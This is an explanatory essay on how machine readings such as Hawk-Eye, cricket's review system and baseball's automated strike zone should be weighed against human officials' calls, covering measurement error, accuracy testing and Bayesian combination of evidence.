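# When a machine reading should overturn a human call: margins, second opinions and review under measurement uncertainty

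## Three ways to use a machine reading after a person has decided

In machine review of human judgment, a person makes a decision and a machine then measures or predicts the same thing. Cricket umpires and many radiologists who read breast scans work under some version of this. The machine makes errors too, so whoever sets up the review has to decide in advance when the machine's result should change the outcome.

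When a cricket ball hits the batter's leg and the fielding side appeals, the umpire has to decide whether the batter is out leg before wicket (lbw). A batter is out lbw if the ball hits their body without first touching the bat and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three upright stumps and two small bails that the batter defends. The Marylebone Cricket Club's law, *Leg before wicket*, adds conditions about where the ball bounced and where it struck the batter.

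One side then asks for a review. A ball-tracking system reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, projects it past the batter's leg, and shows the ball clipping the outside of a stump, with its centre just wide of the wicket. Under the *Decision Review System* (2026), the review protocol of the England and Wales Cricket Board (ECB), the umpire's original decision stands, whether it was out or not out. The ICC, cricket's world governing body, has the same rule in its playing conditions for the 2026 Men's T20 World Cup.

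Many people who follow the game think this is absurd. Whether they are right depends on how much we should trust the picture and why the umpire's opinion should still matter once the picture exists.

### Override, defer and inform

The umpire's decision is the first call, the human judgment made before anyone consults the machine's result. The rule determines what happens to that call next.

In an override, the machine's result replaces the first call without a further human decision. At a tennis tournament that still has line judges, for example, a player can challenge a call of "out". The tracking system then computes where the ball landed, and if the computed mark touches the line, even by a millimetre, the call changes to "in".

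Defer means that the machine's result is too uncertain to count against the first call, so the first call stands. The ball that clips the stump is an example. Cricket calls this "umpire's call", a term the ICC's *Men's ODI Match Appendix A Definitions* reserves for cases where the tracking "indicates a marginal decision". The umpire's original decision stands without anyone judging the delivery again.

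Inform means that a person sees the machine's result and then decides. Suppose a radiologist passes a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as normal, and software then flags a small area as suspicious. The radiologist or a colleague looks at the area again and decides whether to call the patient back for tests.

One rule can combine these uses. In cricket, if the umpire said out, the rule is to override the call when the tracking shows the ball missing the stumps, and to defer to the umpire when it shows the ball clipping them. On paper, the English procedure appears only to inform the umpire. A third umpire, who watches replays away from the field, passes on what the technology shows, and the on-field umpire "will then make their decision" from that information and from memory. But for lbw, the ECB protocol also fixes which tracking result reverses which call, so the umpire has nothing left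 to decide. A practical way to classify any arrangement is to ask whether the person who announces the result could properly have announced a different one.

The technology does not determine how its readings are used. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, whose papers appear on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, observe that cricket and tennis use the same tracking technology in two very different ways.

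### The first call as evidence and as default

A first call can matter for two separate reasons, and people who argue about review often run them together.

The umpire's call is evidence about what happened. The umpire was standing in line with the stumps and watching, so an "out" makes it more likely that the ball was going to hit them. How much more likely depends on how good the umpire is at that kind of decision.

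The human call can also be the default, which holds when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Baseball Prospectus' *Rubbing Mud the Worst Rule in Replay* explains that replay officials use "call confirmed" when the video corroborates the umpire, and "call stands" when the video only falls short of "clear and convincing" evidence of a mistake. A runner who was called out is out in either case. In the play that prompted the article, the call stood because the camera angles were imperfect and it was a little unclear when a fielder holding a base counts as having caught the ball.

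An older disagreement about what umpires are lies behind this. *Nobody's Perfect*, a philosophical piece carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, contrasts people who think of the umpire as a measuring instrument with those who see a special class of player, as much a part of the game as the others. Machine review needs something like the first view. If a ball were out merely because the umpire said so, a tracking system could not be right or wrong about it. But the second view helps to explain why a sport might want the umpire's word to hold when measurement can't settle the call.

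A human call can be a sensible default even when it is weak evidence. In cricket, when a fielder dives for a catch near the edge of the field, both umpires may be too far away to tell whether the ball bounced first. Under the ECB protocol, umpires who cannot decide must refer the catch to the third umpire, but they must also give a "soft signal" of out or not out, which stands if the replays are inconclusive. The signal is very weak evidence, since the umpires have just admitted that they could not tell, but it works well enough as a default because it guarantees an answer, comes from someone with no stake in the match, and is on record before anybody sees a replay.

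A coin toss would have the same merits, but the umpire's guess has two advantages over it. The guess is probably right slightly more often than not, and it keeps the televised game close to the ordinary one, in which an umpire without cameras would also have to guess. The obvious objection is that a guess then decides a wicket. The ICC conditions for the T20 World Cup omit the soft signal for catches, and the third umpire determines whether the catch was good.

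The two roles are completely separate when the default applies to a question that the umpire never considered. Suppose an umpire rules a batter out caught, believing that the ball brushed the bat. The batter asks for a review, and the sound-based detector finds that the ball touched only the pad. The batter was not caught but might be out lbw, so the third umpire checks that too. The ICC text makes the umpire's original decision the "default reference" for this second question, which means that a ball clipping the stumps puts the batter out. An umpire who thought the ball had hit the bat had no reason to judge whether it was going on to hit the wicket, so the original "out" settles the lbw question despite carrying almost no information about it.

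The default when a reading is inconclusive can also be a fixed rule instead of a person's decision. When replays cannot show whether the ball reached the boundary, the ECB presumes that it did not, whatever the on-field umpire may have thought.

Defaults also differ in strength. *The Jurisprudence of Sports and Standards of Appellate Review for Instant Replay* (Blackman, 2011) reproduces an abstract in which the legal scholar Mitchell Berman describes the conventional view in sport, that a reviewer with any doubt should let the call stand "even if he thinks it very probably wrong". If an official reviews 100 calls and has a well-calibrated 80% confidence that each was a mistake, letting them all stand produces about 80 wrong outcomes, while reversing them all produces about 20. Anyone who defends the strong default has to show that some other benefit, such as shorter stoppages or preserving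 the umpire's authority, justifies the 60 extra errors.

*Umpire's Call explained*, an article on Australian cricket's official site, quotes a similar defence from Anil Kumble, speaking as head of the ICC's cricket committee. Kumble said that the review system exists to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire as the decision-maker on the field, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved with the technology". He combines an argument about the umpire's role with one about evidence, since nobody can observe where the ball would have gone. The argument about the umpire's role would hold even if the tracking were much better.

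Keeping the arguments separate helps avoid counting the same evidence twice. A reviewer may fairly lower the 80% to 65% because a competent umpire saw the incident differently. But if the rule also requires near-certainty before any reversal for the same reason, the umpire's view is counted again, so that requirement needs a different justification.

### How readings go wrong

Suppose engineers drop a ball on the same known spot 100 times and record where a tracking system puts it. The readings will differ by a few millimetres, and this scatter is called random error. If their average lies two millimetres to the left of the true spot, the system also has a bias of two millimetres. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not bias, and in a match there is only one reading per ball. People make both kinds of error too. An umpire's standards may vary from day to day and may also consistently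 favour the batter.

The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each reading and the mean. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

How this affects a ruling depends on how close the ball was to the line. The table gives the chance that an imaginary tracker with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres puts the ball on the wrong side. The last two columns add a bias of 2 millimetres towards "out".

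| True distance from the line | No bias | Biased towards "out", ball truly in | Biased towards "out", ball truly out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 42% | 58% | 27% |
| 3 mm | 27% | 42% | 16% |
| 5 mm | 16% | 27% | 8% |
| 10 mm | 2% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 15 mm | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

At a margin of 15 millimetres, the machine is nearly always right. At one millimetre it is little better than a coin toss, and with the bias it misjudges balls that were in more often than not. The bias also favours one player over the other, which random error alone does not do.

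A machine that gives yes-or-no answers can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a "yes" when the truth is no, such as when software flags a healthy breast or ball tracking predicts that a ball would have hit the stumps when it would have missed. A false negative is a "no" when the truth is yes, such as when software fails to flag a cancer. Designers can usually reduce one kind of mistake at the expense of the other by moving the threshold for a "yes". Software that flags areas on weaker evidence will miss fewer cancers but send more healthy people for tests. Because a missed cancer and an unnecessary test are not equally bad, the threshold with the fewest total errors may not be the best.

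Reviews tend to involve the cases where machine readings are least reliable. Hardly anyone disputes a ball that landed half a metre out, because the players and the official all saw the same thing. Disputes arise near the boundary, where people find it hard to tell and the machine's error is large compared with the distance it has to measure. If 950 of 1,000 balls land well clear of the line and 50 land 3 millimetres from it, the unbiased tracker in the table gets roughly 14 of the 50 wrong and virtually none of the rest. Its error rate is 1.4% over all the balls, but 27% over the balls that players are likely to argue about. An accuracy figure averaged over every case can therefore be a very poor guide to accuracy in the cases that come to review.

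An important exception is when a person makes a gross mistake on an easy call, perhaps because a player blocked the umpire's view. The case for overriding the call is strongest here, because the ball was so far from the boundary that the machine's error hardly matters.

### What a designer has to settle

Choosing among override, defer and inform comes down to a series of questions. The later ones are hard to answer without the earlier ones.

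1. What exactly is the question, does the machine measure that or only something close to it, and how wrong is it on close cases?
2. How much should the first call count as evidence against a reading of that quality?
3. How wide should the margin be, meaning the band of readings around a boundary within which the machine may not decide alone, and what happens inside it? Cricket's lbw rule is a detailed written answer.
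4. Should doubt always favour the same side, and when is it acceptable to rule with no margin at all?
5. If a person and a machine disagree and neither automatically prevails, who settles it? Breast screening programmes have to deal with this routinely.
6. Should the person reach a judgment before seeing the machine's result, and in what form should that result arrive?
7. How will officials, players or doctors change their behaviour once they know that a call can go to review?
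8. What happens when the machine breaks down, or goes wrong without anyone noticing?
9. How should all of this read as a written rule, for instance one that governs a handoff between a person and an AI system?

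## Establishing what the machine measures and how wrong it can be

Nobody can say how accurate a machine is before settling what it should measure. Baseball took seven years to settle this, although its rulebook already defined the strike zone. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) examines how Major League Baseball (MLB) developed its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which the league first tested in 2019 and brought into every regular-season game in 2026. The researchers interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, attended games and umpire training camps, and reconstructed the versions of the system the league had tried.

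### Turning the strike zone into something a machine can call

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a "ball" if it missed. The rulebook zone is an invisible box above home plate, the slab that the batter stands beside. It runs from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, measured as the batter stands ready to swing. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball crosses any part of the box.

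The ABS zone is as wide as the rulebook zone but differs from it in almost every other way. The table compares the rulebook zone with the ABS versions that Wang and colleagues traced. They worked largely from press reports, so some of the dates are approximate.

| Feature | Rulebook | Versions MLB tried | Zone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between shoulders and top of pants, in stance | Based on height (2019), 56% of height (2021), 51% (2022), based on stance (2023) | 53.5% of standing height |
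| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in stance | Based on height (2019), 28% of height (2021), 27% (2022), based on stance (2023) | 27% of standing height |
| Width | Width of the plate, 17 inches | 17 inches (2019), 19 inches (2020) | 17 inches |
| Depth | Box over the whole plate | Box (2019), flat plane at the front of the plate or 10 inches from its back tip (2021) | Flat plane at the middle of the plate |

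The zone was hard to measure from a batter's stance because the cameras track joints, and there is no joint where the rulebook puts the top of the zone. For the 2023 trial, the league set the bottom at the bend of the back knee and the top eight inches above the middle of the hips. It then went back to using height, citing unreliable data. Height is much easier to measure. According to Newsday, the league measures players without shoes between 10 a.m. and noon, because people get shorter as the day goes on, and an outside laboratory, the Southwest Research Institute, verifies the data. The drawback is that a batter who crouches now has the same zone as an equally tall batter who stands upright.

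The league set the top of the zone at 53.5% of a batter's height through trial and adjustment, not from a principle of baseball. It wanted batters to hit the ball more often, but when it shrank the zone to reduce strikeouts, pitchers gave up more walks. The final setting produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing. Michigan Public (2025) reports that officials also lowered the zone after players found it taller than they expected. For a batter six feet tall, going from 56% to 51% of height lowers the top by 3.6 inches, more than twenty times the tracking error that the league quotes. The choice of definition therefore affected far more pitches than tracking error did.

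The league gave up the box because of curveballs. A curveball drops so steeply that it can clip the front of the box at knee height and be well below the zone a few inches later. The rulebook counts that pitch as a strike, but umpires rarely call it one. An MLB executive recalled umpires warning that if they started calling it, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". The league replaced the box with a flat plane, then moved the plane back 8.5 inches, from the front of the plate to the middle. A pitch falling at an angle of ten degrees drops another inch and a half in that distance, enough to turn many of these disputed strikes into balls.

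Wang and colleagues conclude that we should treat an enforcement technology as the rule itself rather than an approximation of it. They compare ABS to the umpire in an old joke who insists that pitches "ain't nothin'" until he calls them. On this view, asking how far the system departs from the rulebook is less useful than asking how people experience it. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, takes a similar position in *Automated Balls and Strikes*. It now scores umpires against the ABS zone because it regards the challenge system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is".

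The argument works for the strike zone but not for the ball's location. MLB can stipulate that the top of the zone is at 53.5% of a batter's height, and no measurement could prove that stipulation false, although people may think it a bad one. Where the ball crossed the plane is a physical fact, and the cameras can get it wrong. If someone knocked them a centimetre out of alignment, the system would still rule on every challenged pitch, but some rulings would be wrong by the league's own definition.

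A league could go further and define a strike as whatever the system outputs. Collins and Evans, in *You cannot be serious!*, a 2008 paper on ball tracking, point out that cricket already has a similar rule for the bails. If a ball brushes the stumps and no bail falls, the batter is not out, and people call it luck instead of inaccuracy. But everyone on the field can see whether a bail fell, whereas two tracking systems might disagree about the same pitch. With no right answer apart from the output, the league would have no grounds for choosing between them.

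### Observing a landing and predicting a path

Hawk-Eye, the company whose cameras track the ball for ABS, also supplies tennis and cricket. Its *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) describes the tennis version. Software finds the centre of the ball in the images from up to ten cameras, combines the views into a three-dimensional position, and repeats this frame by frame to build a path. It then uses the path to calculate the area of court that the ball touched.

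That area is hard to define. The International Tennis Federation (ITF), which tests such systems, explains in *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) that a ball flattens when it lands and then slides or rolls, all in less than a hundredth of a second. The mark it leaves may not match the area it touched. On clay, particles that the ball never touched may shift and enlarge the mark. On a hard court, the ball may not press hard enough to leave a mark when it first makes contact, so the mark is too small.

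Collins and Evans describe a dispute at a 2007 match in Dubai, where the system ruled a shot in but Rafael Nadal could see a mark outside the line. Both the umpire and Nadal's opponent agreed that the ball looked out. Dubai's courts are hard, so the ball could have touched the line before it began to leave a mark. The mark was decent evidence against the machine but did not prove it wrong. Collins and Evans also observe that neither a line painted on grass nor a furry ball has an edge sharp to the millimetre.

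In tennis, a tester can film the ball landing with a faster camera and compare the footage with the machine's reading. For an lbw decision in cricket, the machine predicts the path the ball would have taken if it hadn't hit the batter, so the tester has no actual path to film.

Small errors grow when a path is extended. Suppose a tracker measures the ball's sideways position at two points a distance *d* apart, each with an independent random error of standard deviation *s*, and continues the straight line for a further distance *L*. The standard deviation of the predicted position is then

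*s* × √((1 + *L*/*d*)² + (*L*/*d*)²).

With *s* at 2 mm, predicting two metres ahead from two metres of observed flight gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm. If the tracker records only 60 cm of flight, the standard deviation rises to about 11 mm. Real systems use more than two points and allow for curves, so these figures are illustrative, but real predictions also become less certain when the cameras record less of the flight. Paul Hawkins, Hawk-Eye's inventor, told Cricinfo in 2006 that predictions were accurate to within 5 mm in most cases, and to within 20 mm even when the ball hit the pad very soon after bouncing.

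### The ball that was in by 1 mm

In the fourth set of the 2007 Wimbledon final between Nadal and Roger Federer, Nadal challenged an "out" call. Hawk-Eye showed the ball touching the baseline by 1 mm, so the call changed. Federer asked the umpire whether the machine could be turned off.

The sociologists Collins and Evans compared that 1 mm with the 3.6 mm average error that Hawk-Eye gave on its website. They calculated that if the errors followed a bell curve, one reading in 20 could be off by more than 9 mm and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm. They had no access to the company's data and called these "as if" calculations. They also listed 18 questions they would have liked the company to answer, including whether the error is larger along the ball's direction of travel than across it.

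The ITF's approval test could not show whether the 1 mm call was right. At the time, a system had to call every ball correctly unless it landed within 5 mm of the line's outside edge. The average error on any one line could not exceed 5 mm, and no single error could exceed 10 mm. The ITF confirmed to Collins and Evans that a system could pass even if it measured a ball as 2 mm in when it was 4 mm out.

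There were also few test balls near the line. An evaluation usually included 100 to 120 impacts, and about a tenth of them landed within 5 mm of the line. Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?* reports Hawkins saying that the system had made the right call every time in tests. That is good evidence about balls 30 or 40 mm from the line. It is rather weak evidence about the closest ones, because a system that misjudged a quarter of them would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of calling ten in a row correctly.

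Hawkins responded to the criticism in an interview with Lippe and Kerschbaumer (2008), in *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect*, saying that the company did not claim to get every call right, only a very high percentage. He also pointed out that judging the exact moment of first contact on the ITF's film is slightly subjective, so no system could ever score 0 mm. That is a fair point, so some of the 3.6 mm may come from the film rather than from Hawk-Eye. The company also said that its errors did not follow a bell curve, but according to Popular Science it did not publish the pattern they did follow.

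This Is Hampshire reports that Ian Ritchie, chief executive of the All England Club, which hosts Wimbledon, explained the call there by saying that a tennis ball presses and skids as it lands, which deceives the eye. This is a reason to distrust the people who saw the ball out, but it doesn't make the machine's reading more precise. In its own analysis, the company conceded that it could not prove the ball was 1 mm in.

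Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show the uncertainty. A replay could draw a ring or an oval around the ball to mark where it might have been, or give a percentage. It could also carry a warning that viewers were watching a calculation. Stuart Miller, the ITF's head of science and technology, agreed that every measuring device has some error but doubted that Hawk-Eye should be used to educate the public.

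Wang and colleagues' interviews suggest the worry was justified. When a player challenges a pitch, MLB shows an animation of about ten seconds that ends with a close-up of the ball at the edge of the zone. One fan called the system "99% accurate", and another thought its margin of error was "very slim". Both cited the animation as a reason for their confidence, although it contains no information about error. Eleven fans found through the researchers' acquaintances can't represent the public, but their answers show how viewers can mistake the animation for evidence of accuracy.

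Collins and Evans also proposed the Automated Decision Principle, that a machine should reduce people's random errors but reproduce their systematic ones. If every line judge would see a skidding ball as out, the machine should call it out too, so that the professional game stays close to the one played without cameras. MLB did much the same when it moved the plane to match the way umpires treat curveballs, but it made the ABS zone a rectangle even though the zone umpires actually call tends to be oval, according to Newsday. A designer who adopts the principle still has to choose which systematic errors to keep.

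### Published accuracy figures

The most traceable error figure for tennis comes from the ITF's 2006 tests. Hawk-Eye's 2016 document reports an average error of 2.6 mm in those tests, measured against a high-speed camera on the court. It does not explain why the company's website gave 3.6 mm in 2008. An article by the law firm Burges Salmon about Wimbledon in 2025 mentions a reported accuracy of 2.2 mm. The three figures may come from different tests, so they are poor evidence that the system has become more accurate.

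The ITF now awards systems Gold, Silver or Bronze status. Gold, the level for elite events, keeps the old limits of 5 mm for the average error on a line and 10 mm for any single impact, and still allows wrong calls within 5 mm of the edge. A tournament that hires a Gold system knows that the system met these limits, but not whether its average error was 1 mm or 4.9 mm.

MLB's guide to the 2026 rules, *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*, gives a margin of error of "around one-sixth of an inch", or about 4 mm. This may be the median error, which league officials put at 0.17 inches in a 2025 *New York Times* article cited by Wang and colleagues. If so, half of all readings miss by more than the stated margin, though many people will assume that a margin of error covers nearly all of them. The officials also said they were 99% confident that a reading would be within 0.48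 inches. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Automated Ball-Strike System*, officials gave *The Athletic* a figure of 0.39 inches for 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues found no official performance metrics for ABS, so all these figures rest on statements by the league.

Cricket's figures are the hardest to check. Hawkins's 5 mm figure came from the company's own tests, in which a bowling machine delivered thousands of balls. Staff cut the camera feed about two metres before the stumps and compared the predicted position with where the ball hit. The design was sensible, but Collins and Evans could find no account of how the errors varied with speed, spin or the length of flight after the bounce.

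The ICC has also paid for outside testing. *DRS*, a newsgroup post by cricketrulez (2012), quotes an ICC statement that Ed Rosten, a computer-vision expert from Cambridge, had checked ball tracking in a recent Test series and found the results "100% in agreement" with his own assessments. That figure measures agreement about outcomes, and the statement includes neither an error in millimetres nor the number of close cases. The ICC later commissioned engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to assess its review technology, but detailed error figures from that work do not appear to be public.

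### From an average error to a probability

An official looking at the 1 mm call would want to know how likely it is that the ball was in. Calculating that from an average error takes only a few steps, but it requires further assumptions.

If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their standard deviation. An average size of 3.6 mm therefore gives a standard deviation of 3.6/0.8 = 4.5 mm, which is called the standard uncertainty of the measurement. A ball shown 1 mm in was truly in unless the system placed it more than 1 mm too far in. One millimetre is 0.22 standard deviations, and about 59% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the probability that the ball was in is about 0.59.

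The answer depends on five assumptions:

1. The 3.6 mm is the average size of the error across the line. If it is the straight-line distance between the true and measured landing points, and the errors are equal in both directions, the standard deviation across the line is about 2.9 mm and the probability rises to 0.64.
2. The errors follow a bell curve.
3. There is no bias, either in locating the ball or in locating the line.
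4. The system could track this shot as well as it tracks the average shot.
5. Before the reading, the ball was equally likely to have landed anywhere near the edge. This leaves out other evidence, including the original call of "out".

The next table shows how the probability that the ball was truly in varies as some of these assumptions change.

| Assumption about the errors | Shown 1 mm in | Shown 5 mm in | Shown 10 mm in |
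|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, average 3.6 mm | 59% | 87% | 99% |
| Bell curve, average 2.6 mm | 62% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Sharper peak and longer tails (Laplace), average 3.6 mm | 62% | 88% | 97% |
| All errors up to 7.2 mm equally likely, none larger | 57% | 85% | 100% |
| First row, plus a 2 mm bias towards "in" | 41% | 75% | 96% |
| First row, with twice the spread for a hard shot | 54% | 71% | 87% |

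Hawkins's objection about the bell curve barely affects the Wimbledon call. With an average error of 3.6 mm and no bias, the probability that the ball was in is between 57% and 62% for every shape in the table. A small bias matters much more, because it can make the ball more likely out than in.

The shape of the error distribution does matter for large errors. With the same 3.6 mm average, the system would be wrong by more than 10 mm on 2.7% of balls under the bell curve, 6.2% with the longer tails, and none in the fourth row. Here the ITF's test supports Hawkins. If the errors followed a bell curve with an average of 3.6 mm, a system would have about a 7% chance of making no error above 10 mm in 100 impacts. Hawk-Eye passed, so either its large errors were rarer than Collins and Evans supposed or its average in the test was lower, as the 2.6 mm figure suggests.

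The same method gives a rough estimate of how often Hawk-Eye's rulings on tennis challenges are wrong. The vision researcher George Mather told Collins and Evans that, of 1,380 challenges he studied, about 13% involved balls that Hawk-Eye measured within 5 mm of the line, and about 25% involved balls within 10 mm. If the distances are spread evenly within those bands and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 3.6 mm implies about 63 wrong rulings, and 2.6 mm implies about 46. So probably 3 to 5 rulings in 100 were wrong. That is a good record overall, but the replay looks just as certain when the ruling is wrong.

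For baseball, the first assumption needs more care. If MLB's 0.17 inches were the median error along one axis, a bell curve would put 99% of readings within 0.65 inches, well above the 0.48 that the league reports. The figures fit better if they measure distance in the plane of the zone, combining height and width, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 inches along each axis. In that case, a pitch shown a tenth of an inch above the zone was above it about three times in four.

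### What to ask of an accuracy test

A designer choosing a machine should start by asking for its error rate close to the boundary, which a single overall accuracy figure would not show. The ITF's Silver and Bronze standards come closer to specifying this rate than its Gold standard does. A Silver system must be right on 80% of balls within 25 mm of the line's outside edge and on 95% of those between 25 and 100 mm. A Bronze system must be right on only 65% of balls within 25 mm on lines that run across the court.

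The test also needs enough close cases. To show with 95% confidence that a machine errs on fewer than 5% of them, the machine must judge 59 close cases without a mistake. Records from real matches are a poor substitute, because when the ITF audits match data, it counts a call as incorrect only if it was clearly wrong. The audits can therefore detect breakdowns, but they provide almost no information about the machine's accuracy on balls 3 mm from the line.

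Error can also vary a good deal with the conditions. The ITF tests hard, grass and clay courts separately, and approves a system for outdoor use only after outdoor tests. The Bronze standard is more lenient for lines across the court than for lines along it, which fits Collins and Evans's suspicion that error is greater in the direction of travel. The ITF's routine checks at tournaments use balls arriving at 80 to 120 km/h, but a fast serve can leave the racket at twice that speed, so a buyer who cares about serves should ask for a test that includes them.

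Venues differ too, so the system has to be set up properly at each court. Cosmos' *Order in the court* describes technicians measuring every line, checking the surface for undulations with a laser, and placing more than 70 balls at known positions to align the cameras. The ITF warned in *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2020) that a pass applied only to the place, days and conditions of the test, and urged tournaments to check the system where they meant to use it. A change to the cameras or software is another reason to test again, and the ITF requires vendors to report any change that might affect performance.

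The largest errors should be reported separately, because an average can hide them. In the tournament checks, the ITF adds the average error in millimetres, the number of errors above 10 mm, and the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance. It divides the total by the square root of the number of shots and multiplies by ten. A Gold system passes if the score is below 10. Over 30 shots, a system with an average error of 3.6 mm, no wrong calls and one error above 10 mm scores 8.4 and passes. That may be reasonable for a quick check before play, but a designer would want to know how large that error was and what caused it.

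Sometimes the operator causes the error. In 2010 Hawkins publicly criticised the accuracy of a rival cricket system, and Virtual Eye replied in *Response to Hawkins Open Letter* (2010) that its staff had already logged the delivery in question as an operator error. Tests should therefore include the people who will run the machine, working at match speed.

Finally, someone other than the vendor should compare the machine with a more precise reference. In the ITF's tournament checks, the vendor does much of the work, but a tennis official chooses the locations and supervises. The high-speed camera operator and the tracking system operator should have no direct contact, so that neither can adjust a reading to match the other's.

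The reference measurement also has errors. Cosmos reports that the ITF films at 2,000 frames per second, and a ball travelling at 100 km/h moves about 14 mm between frames. That is why Hawkins could call the moment of contact a matter of judgment. If the machine's errors and the reference's errors are independent, the squares of their spreads add, so a measured spread of 4.5 mm against a reference with a spread of 2 mm would mean the machine's own spread was about 4 mm.

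Testers can't measure a machine's error by using its own readings as the reference. Mather's study of line judges treated Hawk-Eye's reading as the truth, which is harmless when a ball lands 50 mm out but unfair to the judge when it lands 2 mm out. Checking against a second analysis of the same footage is less of a problem, but a fault in the images may affect both analyses. For lbw, balls that pass the batter untouched provide a better and inexpensive reference. Testers can withhold the last two metres of footage from the system, have it predict the ball's path, and compare the prediction with where the ball actually went.

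## Calculating how much the first call should count

The 59% chance that Nadal's ball was in at Wimbledon doesn't take into account the first call, which was "out". Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, can combine that call with the machine's reading.

### Combining the call with the reading

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose an official gets 60% of close balls right, whichever side of the line they land on. The official then calls "out" for 60% of the balls that were out and 40% of those that were in, so an "out" call has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of out. If the official called "out" for 90% of the balls that were out and 90% of those that were in, the ratio would be 1 and the call would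 be worthless as evidence.

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3:1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The starting odds matter a good deal. If one woman in 100 at a screening clinic has cancer, and a positive result is ten times as probable in women who have it as in women who don't, a positive result moves the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. In a group where half the women have cancer, the same result gives a probability of about 91%.

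For a line call, the rule has three inputs:

odds that the ball was in = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the reading × likelihood ratio of the first call

The prior odds are the odds someone should give that the ball was in before learning the machine's reading or the official's call. If the ball was equally likely to land anywhere near the line, they are 1 to 1. Let *m* be the machine's reading in millimetres inside the line, *s* its standard deviation, and Φ the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Based on the reading alone, the probability of "in" is Φ(*m*/*s*). With even prior odds, the reading's likelihood ratio is Φ(*m*/*s*) divided by 1 − Φ(*m*/*s*).

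Hawk-Eye's published average error implies a standard deviation of 4.5 mm. A reading of 1 mm in then gives a probability of 0.59 that the ball was in, or odds of 1.43 to 1. An "out" call from even an official who is right only 60% of the time divides those odds by 1.5. This leaves odds of 0.95 to 1, a probability of about 0.49, which is enough to tip the decision to "out". At 3 mm in, the same call lowers the probability from 0.75 to about 0.66, so the reading should still overturn the call. At 10 mm, it lowers the probability only from 0.987 to 0.980.

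Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested the same calculation on photographs. They worked out how often people gave each label to each kind of picture, then multiplied those rates by an image-recognition program's probabilities. On one set of images, people were wrong 4.6% of the time, the program 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On a set of distorted pictures, the error rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. In one example, a person mistook a bear for a dog. The program had given "bear" a probability of 78%, and the person's answer lowered it to 74%, so the combined answer was still "bear".

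The gain depends on having the program's probabilities, not just its answers. A weighted vote between two bare answers can't beat the better voter, because the one with more weight wins every disagreement. If a tracking system reported only "in" or "out", nobody could tell which of its readings to distrust.

### How wide the band should be

The first call should prevail when the official is more likely to be right than the machine. If the official's accuracy is *a*, that is the case whenever the reading is within

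*s* × Φ⁻¹(*a*)

of the line. Φ⁻¹(*a*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *a* of the bell curve lies. Kerrigan and colleagues prove a more general result. With two possible answers, the combination is right when the machine's odds on the correct answer, multiplied by the person's, come to at least 1.

With *s* at 4.5 mm, the band extends 1.1 mm either side of the line for an official who is right 60% of the time, 3.0 mm at 75% and 5.8 mm at 90%. The band grows in proportion to the machine's standard deviation, so a designer who assumes 4.5 mm when the true figure for a hard shot is 9 mm will make it half as wide as it should be. Kerrigan and colleagues saw the same effect when they altered a program's confidence without changing its answers. The person's judgment counted for too little when the program was overconfident and too much when it was underconfident.

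The accuracy in the formula has to be the official's accuracy on balls this close, which is much worse than the official's overall record. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) used Hawk-Eye records to score tennis officials at tournaments where players could not yet challenge calls. The officials were wrong on about 14% of balls within 100 mm of the line and about 33% of those within 20 mm. George Mather told Times Higher Education that line judges can locate a bounce "to within just a few centimetres". That is impressive for a ball moving at 50 metres per second, but a judge with that precision is close to guessing when the ball lands 2 mm from the line. In *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008), Mather argues that some disputes must come from this uncertainty in what people see, and not only from bias,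 gamesmanship or lapses in concentration.

If an official's errors in locating the ball follow a bell curve, being wrong on 33% of balls within 20 mm of the line implies a standard deviation of about 22 mm. The official would then be right roughly 52% of the time at 1 mm from the line, 55% at 3 mm and 59% at 5 mm. This model predicts an error rate of 9% within 100 mm, but the observed rate is 14%, perhaps because officials sometimes make gross mistakes on easier calls. Treating Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth is a smaller problem, since its errors are small compared with 22 mm.

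A ball with a reading near the line may have landed several millimetres away. Averaged over the places it could have landed, the official's accuracy is about 56%, and the band shrinks to 0.7 mm either side of the line. The ball at Wimbledon was just outside this band. Taking the "out" call into account, it had about a 52% chance of being in.

A band this narrow hardly affects results. Of the 1,380 challenges Mather studied, about 180 involved readings within 5 mm of the line, so perhaps 40 were within 1.1 mm. If officials were right on 60% of those, letting them decide would have produced about two more correct calls. If they were right on 56%, the gain would have been less than one.

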